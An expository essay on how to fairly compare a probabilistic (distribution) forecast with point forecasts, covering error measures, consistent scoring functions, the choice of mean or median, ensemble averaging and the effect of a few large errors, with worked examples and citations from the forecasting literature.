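# Comparing a probabilistic forecast with point forecasts

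## What is being compared when one method gives a distribution and the others a single number?

A forecast of a quantity that nobody knows yet, such as next month's sales or tomorrow's temperature, is usually either a point forecast or a predictive distribution. A point forecast is a single number, while a predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all the values the quantity could take. People choose between forecasting methods by waiting for the outcomes and checking which forecasts came closer. This is simple enough when every method produces the same kind of forecast, but often a statistical model produces a full distribution while the older formulas or human experts it competes with produce one number per case.

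A bakery must decide on Friday how many loaves to bake for Saturday. "Customers will want 200" is a point forecast. A predictive distribution covers every possible level of demand. It might give a 10% chance that customers want fewer than 170 loaves, a 50% chance that they want fewer than 200, and a 10% chance that they want more than 240. These figures also give the baker a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The range from 170 to 240 leaves out 10% at each end, so it is an 80% prediction interval. If the baker will accept running out on one Saturday in ten, she should bake 240 loaves, which she could not work out from the point forecast alone.

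Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the example of a sales manager who wants a single target figure but still faces two opposite risks, since too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales. Chatfield also distinguishes prediction intervals from confidence intervals. A prediction interval is for a future value, which is itself uncertain, while statisticians usually use "confidence interval" for estimates of a fixed but unknown parameter. One of his reasons for wanting intervals is that they let people compare methods more thoroughly, though this requires all the methods to have them.

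Many forecasts are single numbers rather than distributions. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) argues that forecasts ought to be distributions, but says single numbers persist because decisions, markets and reporting rules call for them, because they are easy to communicate, and because of tradition. It is not always clear what such a number stands for. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a point forecast as one number for "the expected or most likely outcome", but the expected outcome and the most likely one can differ. According to *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), the number is typically the mean of a distribution if the developers trained the model on squared error, and the median if they trained it on absolute error. Statisticians call a number computed from a distribution, such as its mean or median, a functional.

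A forecaster can give a distribution as a formula, a set of quantiles (values that the outcome falls below with stated probabilities) or a large sample of simulated outcomes. Any of these forms can be used to answer questions that a point forecast can't, such as how likely demand is to exceed some threshold.

### Measuring the error of a single number

Suppose there are $n$ cases. In case $i$ the outcome is $y_i$ and the point forecast is $x_i$. The forecast error is the gap between them:

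$$e_i = y_i - x_i$$

Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) uses this convention. Some authors subtract the other way round, as in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, but the order doesn't affect the absolute error $|e_i|$, which is the size of the miss. If demand is 8, forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2.

The measures differ in how they turn many errors into one figure. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

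$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

Taking the root brings the result back to the unit of the outcome, loaves rather than squared loaves. The squaring still leaves its mark, because an error twice as large adds four times as much to the sum. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors as they are:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|$$

The median absolute error is the middle value of the absolute errors after one sorts them by size. With an even number of cases it is the average of the middle two:

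$$\text{median absolute error} = \text{median}\left(|e_1|, \dots, |e_n|\right)$$

One can compute all of these for a method on its own. The remaining two need rivals. The share closest is the fraction of cases in which a method's forecast lies nearest the outcome among all the methods in the comparison:

$$\text{share closest of A} = \frac{\text{number of cases in which } |e_i| \text{ is smallest for A}}{n}$$

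The pairwise share sets a method against one named rival and ignores everybody else:

$$\text{pairwise share of A against B} = \frac{\text{number of cases in which } |e_i^{A}| < |e_i^{B}|}{n}$$

Forecasters have used the pairwise share for decades under other names. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, call it Percent Better and compare each method with the random walk, a forecast that repeats the last known value. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, list it as "Percentage Better" and warn that a method's rank depends on which other methods are included. Adding a method to the comparison can also lower another method's share closest, even if that method's forecasts have not changed.

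The ranking of forecasting methods can depend on the error measure. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 methods on 18 annual economic series, once for each of six error measures, and then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The average was 0.34. With 90 series it rose to 0.68, which they took as a sign that the measures were assessing the same thing and that small samples had obscured the agreement. That interpretation looks right for some pairs, such as RMSE and median percentage error, where the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.82. But between RMSE and Percent Better, the only one of the six measures that ignored the size of the errors, it rose just from 0.11 to 0.29.

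Even with a very large sample, error measures can disagree about which forecast is best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A "statistician" knows how the prices arise and always forecasts the true mean, an "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because forecasting the mean does not generally minimize expected absolute error. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of methods on data from an online marketplace, treats it as established that the choice of error measure determines which forecast is best.

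### Three ways to handle the missing distributions

Comparing point forecasts with one another is already difficult. A predictive distribution adds a second difficulty because it contains information that point forecasts lack.

A paper can't compare methods on their intervals if some of them don't supply usable ones. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) compares a method called AutoGP with X-13, a standard program for removing seasonal patterns from data, on 600 simulated series. It scores intervals with the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. X-13 gives prediction intervals for the data themselves but no usable ones for the seasonal component, so the paper reports no interval score for X-13 on that component. In *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023), the new method derives its intervals from thousands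 of simulated futures. The paper compares these with the intervals of several standard methods, but it leaves out the original entrants in the M3 forecasting competition because they supplied no intervals.

Leaving a table cell empty is honest and sometimes the best option, but it means the probabilistic method has not been compared with that rival on intervals. Comparing them requires discarding the distribution's extra information, penalising the point forecast for lacking it, or adding it to the point forecast.

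The analyst can discard the information about uncertainty by reducing the distribution to a single number, such as its mean or median, and scoring that number like any other point forecast, with RMSE or one of the other measures above. All the methods are then compared on the same measure, but a method gets no credit for estimating its uncertainty well. Two distributions with the same centre receive the same score even if one is ten times as wide. The analyst also has to choose which number to use.

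Scoring a point forecast as a distribution penalises it for leaving out uncertainty. A forecast of 200 loaves becomes a distribution that puts all its probability on exactly 200. An error measure for distributions then applies to every method. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The objection is that a baker who forecasts 200 probably does not mean that 199 is impossible.

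One way to compare point forecasts with a probabilistic forecast is to build a distribution around each number, for instance from the method's past errors. But someone other than the original forecaster has then made part of the forecast, so a poor score could be due to either the point forecast or the added distribution.

People use all of these approaches, sometimes together. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs a live leaderboard that mixes methods with and without distributions. It reduces each distribution to its mean for squared error, and scores each single number as a distribution of zero width for CRPS. In one snapshot, TimesFM-2.5 came first on squared error and Chronos-2 came first on CRPS. This is at best suggestive evidence that the two approaches pick different winners, because the two models had nearly equal average win rates on squared error (0.680 and 0.668)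 and the CRPS ranking covered only the eight models from families that produce their own distributions.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, build distributions instead. They compare data-driven and physics-based weather models, all of which give single numbers. RMSE might favour the data-driven models, since developers can train them to minimise squared error but cannot do the same with the physics. Gneiting and colleagues therefore use the same statistical procedure to convert every model's output into distributions, which they then score. They consider it "principally superior" to announce the error measure in advance, and recommend their own procedure for settings where doing so would put the competitors on unequal footings. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and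 Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extend the approach to extreme weather and mention several other ways to make the conversion, such as pooling forecasts from neighbouring places. An analyst who builds distributions therefore also has to justify the conversion method.

### Ten cases and three methods

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows the problem. In each of ten cases, method P gives a predictive distribution, while methods Q and R each give a single number. P's distributions are all normal and therefore symmetric, so the mean and median are equal and it makes no difference here which one represents P. The table gives each method's absolute error, measured for P from the centre of its distribution.

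| Case | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

P's 80% prediction intervals extend 7 either side of the centre in cases 1 to 9. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 5.5. In case 10 the interval extends 30 either side, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23.4. Case 10 is unusual for all three methods. The outcome was 160, and the forecasts were 120 from P (with an interval from 90 to 150), 90 from Q and 80 from R.

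P's ten squared errors add up to 1,921. Their average is 192.1, and the square root of that gives an RMSE of 13.9. P's errors in order are 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 40. The middle two are both 6, so the median absolute error is 6. R's middle two are 3 and 11, so its median is their average, 7. The share closest is the fraction of cases in which a method has the smallest error. R has the smallest error in cases 1 to 5, Q in cases 6 to 8, and P in cases 9 and 10.

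| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 13.9 | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| MAE | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Median absolute error | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Share closest | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Which method is best depends on the measure, even though every measure is calculated from the same thirty errors. P has by far the lowest RMSE but is closest least often. Q has the lowest median absolute error. R is closest most often, in half of all cases, but is worst on every other measure in the table. None of these comparisons uses P's intervals.

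## Which single number should stand for the predictive distribution?

In the ten-case example, the mean and median of each of P's distributions are equal because the distributions are symmetric, so either number can be used. Sales, waiting times and prices can't fall below zero but can be very large, so their distributions often have a long right tail, which pulls the mean well above the median. An analyst then has to choose which number to score, and the choice changes P's measured error even though P's forecast is the same.

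### The mean for squared error, the median for absolute error

Let $Y$ be the unknown outcome, $\mu$ the mean of the predictive distribution and $x$ the number that the forecaster reports. Suppose for now that the distribution is right, meaning that outcomes occur with the probabilities it assigns. Writing the error as $(Y-\mu)+(\mu-x)$ and squaring it gives an expected squared error of

$$E(Y-x)^2 = E(Y-\mu)^2 + 2(\mu-x)\,E(Y-\mu) + (\mu-x)^2$$

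The middle term is zero, because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The first term is the variance of the distribution, which does not depend on $x$. That leaves $(\mu-x)^2$, which is smallest when $x=\mu$, so the mean minimises expected squared error. It is also the best choice for RMSE, since taking a square root does not change which forecast has the lowest value.

For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a small amount $h$. Every outcome above the forecast is now closer by $h$, and every outcome below it is further away by $h$. The expected absolute error therefore changes by roughly

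$$h\,\big[P(Y<x) - P(Y>x)\big]$$

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it reduces the error when more than half lies below. Neither change helps at the median. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, so stretching a tail to ten times its length would not change the median but would move the mean a lot.

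### A skewed example

A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. If the median is 100 and the standard deviation is 1 on the natural log scale, about two thirds of outcomes fall between 37 and 272, and a few are far higher. The mean is $100e^{1/2}$, or about 165.

The standard deviation of the outcomes is about 216, so a forecaster who always reports the mean has an RMSE of about 216. Reporting the median instead adds the squared gap between the mean and the median, about $65^2$, to the average squared error, which raises the RMSE to about 226.

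| Number reported | RMSE | MAE | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 241 | 120 | 46 |
| 100 (the median) | 226 | 113 | 60 |
| 165 (the mean) | 216 | 126 | 100 |

The mean has the lowest RMSE and the median has the lowest MAE, as the derivations require. A forecast of 59 has a much lower median absolute error than the median does (last column), which may be surprising.

A median absolute error of 46 means that half of the outcomes lie within 46 of the forecast. In general, if a forecast $x$ has a median absolute error of $r$, the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$ holds half of the probability. The forecast that minimises $r$ is therefore the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half of the probability. For this lognormal distribution, that interval runs from about 13 to 105, so its midpoint is 59 and it extends 46 either side. An interval centred on 100 has to extend 60 either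 side to hold half of the probability, because it covers more of the thin right tail and less of the high-density region near 40.

The forecast of 59 is a strange answer to someone who asks what to expect, because the outcome exceeds it about 70% of the time. It does well on median absolute error because that measure doesn't depend on how large the worst half of the errors are.

A related optimum applies when a forecast counts as a hit if it lands within some fixed distance of the outcome. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval, twice that distance wide, that holds the most probability. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) calls this the modal midpoint and describes how it approaches the mode, the peak of the distribution, as the distance shrinks to zero. Median absolute error pools all the cases, so it depends on getting half of them within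 a single common distance. When cases differ in how uncertain they are, a forecaster minimising it would use the modal midpoint for that common distance in every case, rather than the midpoint of each distribution's own shortest half-probability interval. For P's normal distributions, all of these midpoints are the centre.

### Telling forecasters what to report

When an analyst asks for "a forecast" and later picks an error measure, the forecaster has had to guess which number would score well. In 1985 Murphy and Daan proposed that forecasters should work to a "directive", such as an instruction to report the expected value, and that the evaluator should use a measure that forecasters minimise by following it. Gneiting turned this into a general definition. Let $S(x,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $T(F)$ be the functional asked for, such as the mean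 of the distribution $F$. The scoring function $S$ is consistent for $T$ if

$$E_F\,S(T(F),Y) \;\le\; E_F\,S(x,Y)$$

for every distribution $F$ in the class under consideration and every alternative forecast $x$. It is strictly consistent if only the requested functional achieves the minimum. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Median absolute error falls outside the definition, since it is the middle value of a set of errors and not an average of penalties.

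Gneiting concludes that the evaluator must either disclose the error measure in advance or name a functional in advance and then use a measure consistent with it. He calls asking for some point forecast and applying some measure afterwards "not a meaningful endeavor". His simulation of asset prices, in which the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, also includes Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge but learns the error measure beforehand. For squared error, Mr. Bayes reports the mean, as the statistician does. For absolute error, he reports the median, which is only 0.455 times the mean. His average absolute error is then 0.86, compared with 0.97 for the statistician, and he easily beats the pessimist.

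Naming a functional does not settle every ranking, because many scoring functions are consistent for the same one. Under mild conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

for some convex (upward-curving) function $\phi$. Choosing $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. For positive quantities, $\phi(t)=-\log t$ gives $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. Suppose that the outcomes in two cases are 10 and 1,000. One forecaster says 10 and 900, and another says 5 and 950. The second has the lower total squared error, 2,525 against 10,000. On the ratio-based measure the first is far ahead, at 0.006 against 0.308, since forecasting 5 when the outcome is 10 is a serious miss in relative terms. Both measures are consistent for the mean.

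Squared error is a reasonable default for scoring forecasts of the mean, but it is one of many consistent scoring functions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to check how far a ranking depends on which one is used. It shows that every scoring function consistent for the mean is a weighted average of elementary scores, each of which corresponds to an investment decision with a particular threshold. If one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well on every consistent scoring function. If each does better at some thresholds, the analyst has to say which decisions matter.

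### One simulated run against an average of many

Many probabilistic methods produce an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. Weather centres do this by running a model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. To score an ensemble on RMSE, analysts normally average its members, which estimates the mean. But if they compare that average with a single run of another model, the comparison partly measures the benefit of averaging.

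It is easy to work out the size of that benefit for a reliable ensemble, in which the real outcome behaves like one more independent draw from the distribution that generated the members. Call the variance of that distribution $\sigma^2$. A single member and the outcome each vary independently around the same mean, so the expected squared difference between them is $2\sigma^2$. The average of $m$ members varies much less, and its expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1+1/m)$. The ratio of the two RMSEs is

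$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/m}}$$

With 11 members this is 1.35, and with a very large ensemble it approaches $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. In the lognormal example, a forecaster who reported one random draw from the correct distribution each time would have an RMSE of about 306, against 216 for one who reported its mean. A rival model could therefore be just as good as P at simulating the world and still have an RMSE 40% higher, only because it was run once.

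The factor of 1.4 assumes a reliable ensemble, and real ensembles often aren't reliable. For any ensemble, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members around that mean. When the members are too similar, that variance is small and averaging reduces the error less. Baran, Nemoda and Horányi (2012), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary*, studied an 11-member ensemble with this problem. If it had been reliable, the observed wind speed would have fallen within the range of the members 83% of the time (10 cases in 12), but it did so only 61% of the time.

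The same relation applies to the ten-case example. If the analyst had represented P by one random draw from each distribution instead of the centre, P's average squared error would have risen, on average, by the average variance of its distributions, about 82. P's RMSE would have risen from 13.9 to about 16.5, still below Q's 22.5, so averaging alone does not explain P's lead on RMSE.

Some point forecasts are not like random draws from a distribution. An ensemble usually includes a control run, which starts from the best available estimate of current conditions and can be more accurate than the other members. Baran and colleagues found a stretch of 23 days in which the control run was much more accurate than the ten other members. A model trained to minimise squared error already produces something close to a mean, which is one argument that RMSE favours AI weather models over single physics-based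 runs. Before comparing P's mean with a rival's number, the analyst should find out how the rival produced it. If it is a single run, it helps to also score one randomly chosen member of P's ensemble, so that readers can see how much of the gap comes from averaging.

### When only one side can choose its number

A probabilistic forecast can provide its mean for RMSE and its median for MAE, whereas a point forecast usually provides only one number for all the measures.

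This is arguably fair, because being able to answer different questions is a real advantage of a distribution, and a user who knows how bad each error would be would benefit from it. But the analyst may only want to know whether P reflects a better understanding of the cases than Q does. Then it matters that Q's owner might have given a different number if asked. Similarly, Hewamalage and colleagues call it unfair for machine learning papers to compare methods on MAE after training only the proposed method on absolute error and all of its competitors on squared error.

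Arora, Taylor and Mak (2020), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, scored the means of their distributions on RMSE and the medians on MAE, as the theory recommends. They forecast how long patients with less urgent conditions at a British hospital would wait for treatment, using four years of records to build the models and a fifth year to test them. Waiting times are strongly skewed, since some patients wait for many hours. Their preferred method, a quantile regression forest, builds a distribution from the waits of similar past patients. One competitor, Q-Lasso, gave only point forecasts. It fits a linear formula by minimising squared error, with a penalty that keeps the formula simple, so its forecast is an estimate of the mean. Arora and colleagues used that forecast for both measures.

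| Method | RMSE, from registration | MAE, from registration | RMSE, from assessment | MAE, from assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 50.1 | 35.1 | 46.6 | 31.5 |
| Quantile regression | 50.8 | 36.0 | 49.0 | 33.9 |
| Q-Lasso | 51.0 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 33.0 |

The errors are in minutes. For waits counted from registration, the forest's error is 2% lower than Q-Lasso's on RMSE and 5% lower on MAE. One would expect a larger gap on MAE if reporting a mean put Q-Lasso at a disadvantage, because MAE favours medians. For waits counted from the initial assessment, however, the forest leads by about 4% on RMSE and 5% on MAE, so there is hardly any sign of a disadvantage. Q-Lasso even has a lower MAE than quantile regression there, although quantile regression was scored on its median. The RMSE columns compare means fairly. The MAE columns are harder to interpret, and scoring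 the forest's mean on MAE as well would have shown how much of its lead came from using the median.

Q-Lasso's target is at least known, but the target of a human expert or an undocumented formula often isn't. Past forecasts can offer clues. Outcomes should exceed a median about half of the time, while the errors of a mean should average about zero. In the lognormal example the outcome exceeds the mean only 31% of the time, so the two would be easy to tell apart with enough cases, though ten would be far too few. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) develops formal methods for estimating the functional from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Such clues are only suggestive, because a forecaster who aims for the median but is biased can look like one who aims for something else.

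### Does matching make any difference?

Forecasters have disagreed for decades about whether to match the forecast to the error measure. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, made the case for matching in a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) restates the argument that a point forecast summarizes a distribution, possibly only an implicit one, and that different measures call for different summaries (functionals). In its example, a skewed gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, goes further and argues that the decision should determine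 the functional, which should then determine how one trains and scores the model.

Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, took the opposite view, arguing that matching is impractical because people use any one forecast for many purposes, and that there was little evidence it would change how methods compare. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, later tested this on the 1,001 series of the M-competition by fitting three forecasting methods with five different error criteria and comparing the accuracy of the forecasts. For the simplest method, the average percentage error varied by at most 0.3 percentage points. The exception was Holt's method, which extends a trend into the future. Its average percentage error 18 periods ahead was 33.6% after fitting on squared error and 50.0% after fitting on a median-based criterion. The choice of criterion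 mattered a great deal there, but the better criterion did not win because it matched the final measure. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) found only small discrepancies between error measures in a large study of average rankings.

This evidence against Kolassa is weaker than it first appears. Makridakis and Hibon varied the criterion for fitting a model, which is different from choosing a number from a finished distribution. The simplest of their methods forecasts a weighted average of past values, whichever criterion sets the weights. On skewed data such an average tends to stay closer to the mean than to the median, so changing the criterion could hardly turn a forecast of the mean into a forecast of the median. The objection that matching is impractical also hardly applies to P, because once P has a distribution, reading off its median as well as its mean takes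 almost no extra work.

Some studies that score both numbers support the claim that the effect is small. Baran and colleagues statistically corrected the Hungarian ensemble's distributions, then scored the mean and median of the result. In the first of their two versions, the median had the lower MAE (1.068 metres per second against 1.076 for the mean) and the mean had the lower RMSE (1.407 against 1.421 for the median), as the theory predicts. Both differences were about 1%. With the uncorrected ensemble, the mean was better on both measures. The derivations above assume a correct distribution, and the uncorrected one was badly wrong. The median of 11 members can also be a noisier estimate than their mean.

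The effect of matching the point forecast to the error measure therefore depends mainly on skewness. In the lognormal example, reporting the mean instead of the median raises MAE by 12%, and reporting the median instead of the mean raises RMSE by 4%. For moderately skewed wind speeds, a mismatch raised the error by about 1%. Even a difference that small can matter when two methods perform similarly. In the hospital study, the forest's RMSE for waits from registration was only 1.4% lower than that of quantile regression.

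Matching also has drawbacks that don't appear in the error tables. Medians, unlike means, usually don't add up across products. If two products have independent demand, each following the gamma distribution above, their medians sum to 3.36 while the median of total demand is 3.67. A shop that used medians to forecast both the individual products and the total would therefore have inconsistent forecasts. Matching also doesn't help if the error measure is badly chosen. Rostami-Tabar describes products that sell so rarely that the median demand on any given day is zero. A forecast of zero every day then minimises MAE but is useless for deciding what to stock.

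On balance, Kolassa is right that the number taken from P should match the measure, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the outcomes. Fildes and Makridakis's doubts are more relevant to the rival forecasts, whose owners may have had many uses in mind or none in particular. When a rival's target is known, the fairest main comparison uses a measure consistent with that target. When it is unknown and the distributions are skewed, the analyst can report both P's mean and its median and score each on every measure. If P beats Q with both, the choice of number did not decide the result. If P wins only after switching from one to the other, the analyst should tell readers, who might otherwise credit P with better forecasts.

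## How much do a few very large errors decide the result?

In the ten-case example, P has a lower RMSE than Q only because of case 10. P's error of 40 in that case accounts for 1,600 of its total squared error of 1,921, or 83%. Q's error of 70 accounts for 4,900 of its 5,068, or 97%. Over the other nine cases, Q has the smaller total squared error, 168 compared with 321 for P.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
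|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all ten cases | 13.9 | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| RMSE, without case 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| MAE, all ten cases | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| MAE, without case 10 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Median absolute error, all ten cases | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Median absolute error, without case 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Without case 10, Q has the lowest RMSE and MAE. Even with case 10, Q would have had the lowest RMSE if its error there had been 41, which is still larger than P's error on that case.

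The median absolute error stays the same for P and Q, but R's falls from 7 to 3, making R the best method on that measure. Five of R's errors are 3 or less and the other five are 11 or more, so with all ten cases the median lies in the gap between the two groups. Dropping one large error moves the median to the largest error in the lower group. The size of an extreme error doesn't affect the median, but adding or removing a case can change it a lot when there is a gap in the middle of the errors.

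### How many bad cases it takes

Suppose Q's error in case 10 had been 7,000 instead of 70, perhaps because someone mistyped the outcome. Q's RMSE would rise from 22.5 to about 2,214 and its MAE from 10.8 to about 704, but its median absolute error would still be 4.

The breakdown point of a measure is the smallest fraction of cases one would have to corrupt to make the measure arbitrarily large. For RMSE a single case is enough, so the breakdown point is 10% with ten cases and 0.1% with a thousand. MAE has the same breakdown point, but large errors influence it less because it doesn't square them. Case 10 accounts for 65% of Q's total absolute error, compared with 97% of its total squared error. The median of ten errors has a breakdown point of 50%, because one would have to corrupt five cases.

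*Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a paper on how much spare stock a firm should hold in case its forecasts are wrong, mentions two high-breakdown measures, the median and the median absolute deviation, as standard choices for contaminated or heavy-tailed data. The median absolute deviation, which is easy to confuse with the median absolute error, measures how far the errors typically lie from their own median. A method whose forecasts are always exactly 50 too low therefore has a median absolute deviation of zero but a median absolute error of 50. *What If TSF* (2026) uses the median absolute deviation to estimate the usual size of a model's errors without a few extreme ones distorting the result. That use is sensible, but a comparison of accuracy needs the median absolute error, because a constant bias should count against a method.

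A measure that is insensitive to extreme errors is also insensitive to improvements in them. If Q's error in case 10 were cut from 70 to 10, Q's RMSE would fall from 22.5 to 5.2, but its median absolute error would not change. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little value for this reason when they were developing rules for weighting the forecasts of several methods. Percent Better, the share of series on which a method beats the random walk, is also insensitive. It doesn't change when a method that is already ahead on a series gets closer to the outcome, or when a terrible forecast improves but is still slightly worse than the random walk's.

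### The Bayesian method and the five series

The best-known dispute over large errors came out of the M-competition, which Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) describe in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*. Experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and countries, as far as 18 periods ahead. The organisers reported five summary measures, including the mean square error. One entry was a Bayesian method, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them as data arrive.

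Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, called the Bayesian method the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in *Apples, oranges and mean square error* (1988) and, according to Armstrong and Collopy, found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking and the rest had little effect on it.

In the same year, Fildes and Makridakis traced the problem to scale in their paper *Forecasting and loss functions*. Some series consisted of much larger numbers than others, and so had much larger errors. A few such series can decide the result. If 996 series have errors of about 1 and five have errors of about 100, the five account for 50,000 of the 50,996 total squared error, or 98%. The size of the numbers also depends on the units. Converting a series from pounds to pence multiplies its squared errors by 10,000, although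 the forecasts are no worse.

Zellner was right that the Bayesian method had the lowest RMSE, but that was evidence about a handful of series, and he had drawn a conclusion about all 1,001. Chatfield returned to the subject in a commentary published with *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Armstrong and Collopy's reply to their critics. He thought mean square error was perfectly reasonable for comparing forecasts of a single series, but that averaging it across series in different units could be "disastrous". He advised readers to disregard the competition's results on that measure.

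### Does the ranking hold up on other series?

If a few series decide a ranking, another sample of series should produce a different one. Armstrong and Collopy tested this with 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition. They divided each set into five subsamples of about 20 series, ranked the forecasting methods within each subsample (11 methods for annual data and 13 for quarterly), and correlated the rankings for every pair of subsamples. A measure is reliable in this sense if it ranks the methods similarly in each subsample. The table gives the average correlations for four of their six measures.

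| Measure | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When forecasting methods were ranked by RMSE, the ranking from one subsample barely predicted the ranking from another. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, the correlation between the rankings was slightly negative. Percent Better was the most reliable of the six error measures.

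Armstrong and Collopy were surprised to find that the median percentage error was less reliable than the mean percentage error. Resistance to outliers evidently does not guarantee a stable ranking. One possible reason is that the median of only 18 or 20 errors can jump when the sample changes, as R's median does when case 10 is removed.

They also estimated that RMSE would need 170 annual series to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reached with 18. That figure is doubtful because their formula takes the number of items ranked, here 11 methods, and they entered the number of series instead.

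More importantly, they calculated RMSE from raw errors, so its poor performance reflects differences in scale between series as well as the squaring. Another of their results suggests that scale was the main cause. They ranked the 11 methods on all 90 annual series using Theil's U2, which squares the errors but removes the scale by dividing the result for each series by the random walk's. They then ranked the methods again using a similar ratio based on absolute errors, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. Squaring therefore made almost no difference once scale was removed, although they averaged across series with the geometric mean, which would also have reduced the effect of extreme ratios.

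Reliability alone is not enough, since ranking the methods alphabetically would be perfectly reliable. Armstrong and Collopy therefore averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus and checked how closely each measure's ranking matched it. The correlation was 0.62 for RMSE and 0.69 for Percent Better, but about 0.9 for both percentage errors. In another of the commentaries, the population forecaster Dennis Ahlburg said he would give the consensus less weight, because it counts against any measure with a different focus from the rest. That seems right, since a measure that emphasises large errors should rank methods differently from measures that don't.

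In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001), Armstrong nevertheless advised against using RMSE to compare methods across series, even in studies as large as the M-competition. By then practice had changed. In a 1981 survey that he cites, RMSE was the most popular measure, preferred by 48% of academics and 33% of practitioners. In a 1995 survey of 207 forecasting executives, 10% used it and 52% used the mean absolute percentage error. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) still finds no consensus on the best measure, but says that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. The number of series is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. The M-competition's 1,001 series were too few because all but five had little effect on the result.

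### Mistakes, differences of scale and real extremes

A large error can come from a mistake in the data, a difference of scale or a truly extreme event. An analyst should find out which before choosing a remedy.

Very large errors that come from mistakes in the data need correcting. Armstrong describes a 1986 study for the US Congress that estimated that the richest 0.5% of families held 25% of the country's wealth in 1963 and 35% in 1983. The survey had credited one heavily weighted respondent with $200 million instead of $2 million. Correcting this lowered the 1983 estimate to 27% and removed most of the apparent increase. A robust measure would have limited the effect of such a mistake, but checking the largest values against their source allows the mistake itself to be corrected.

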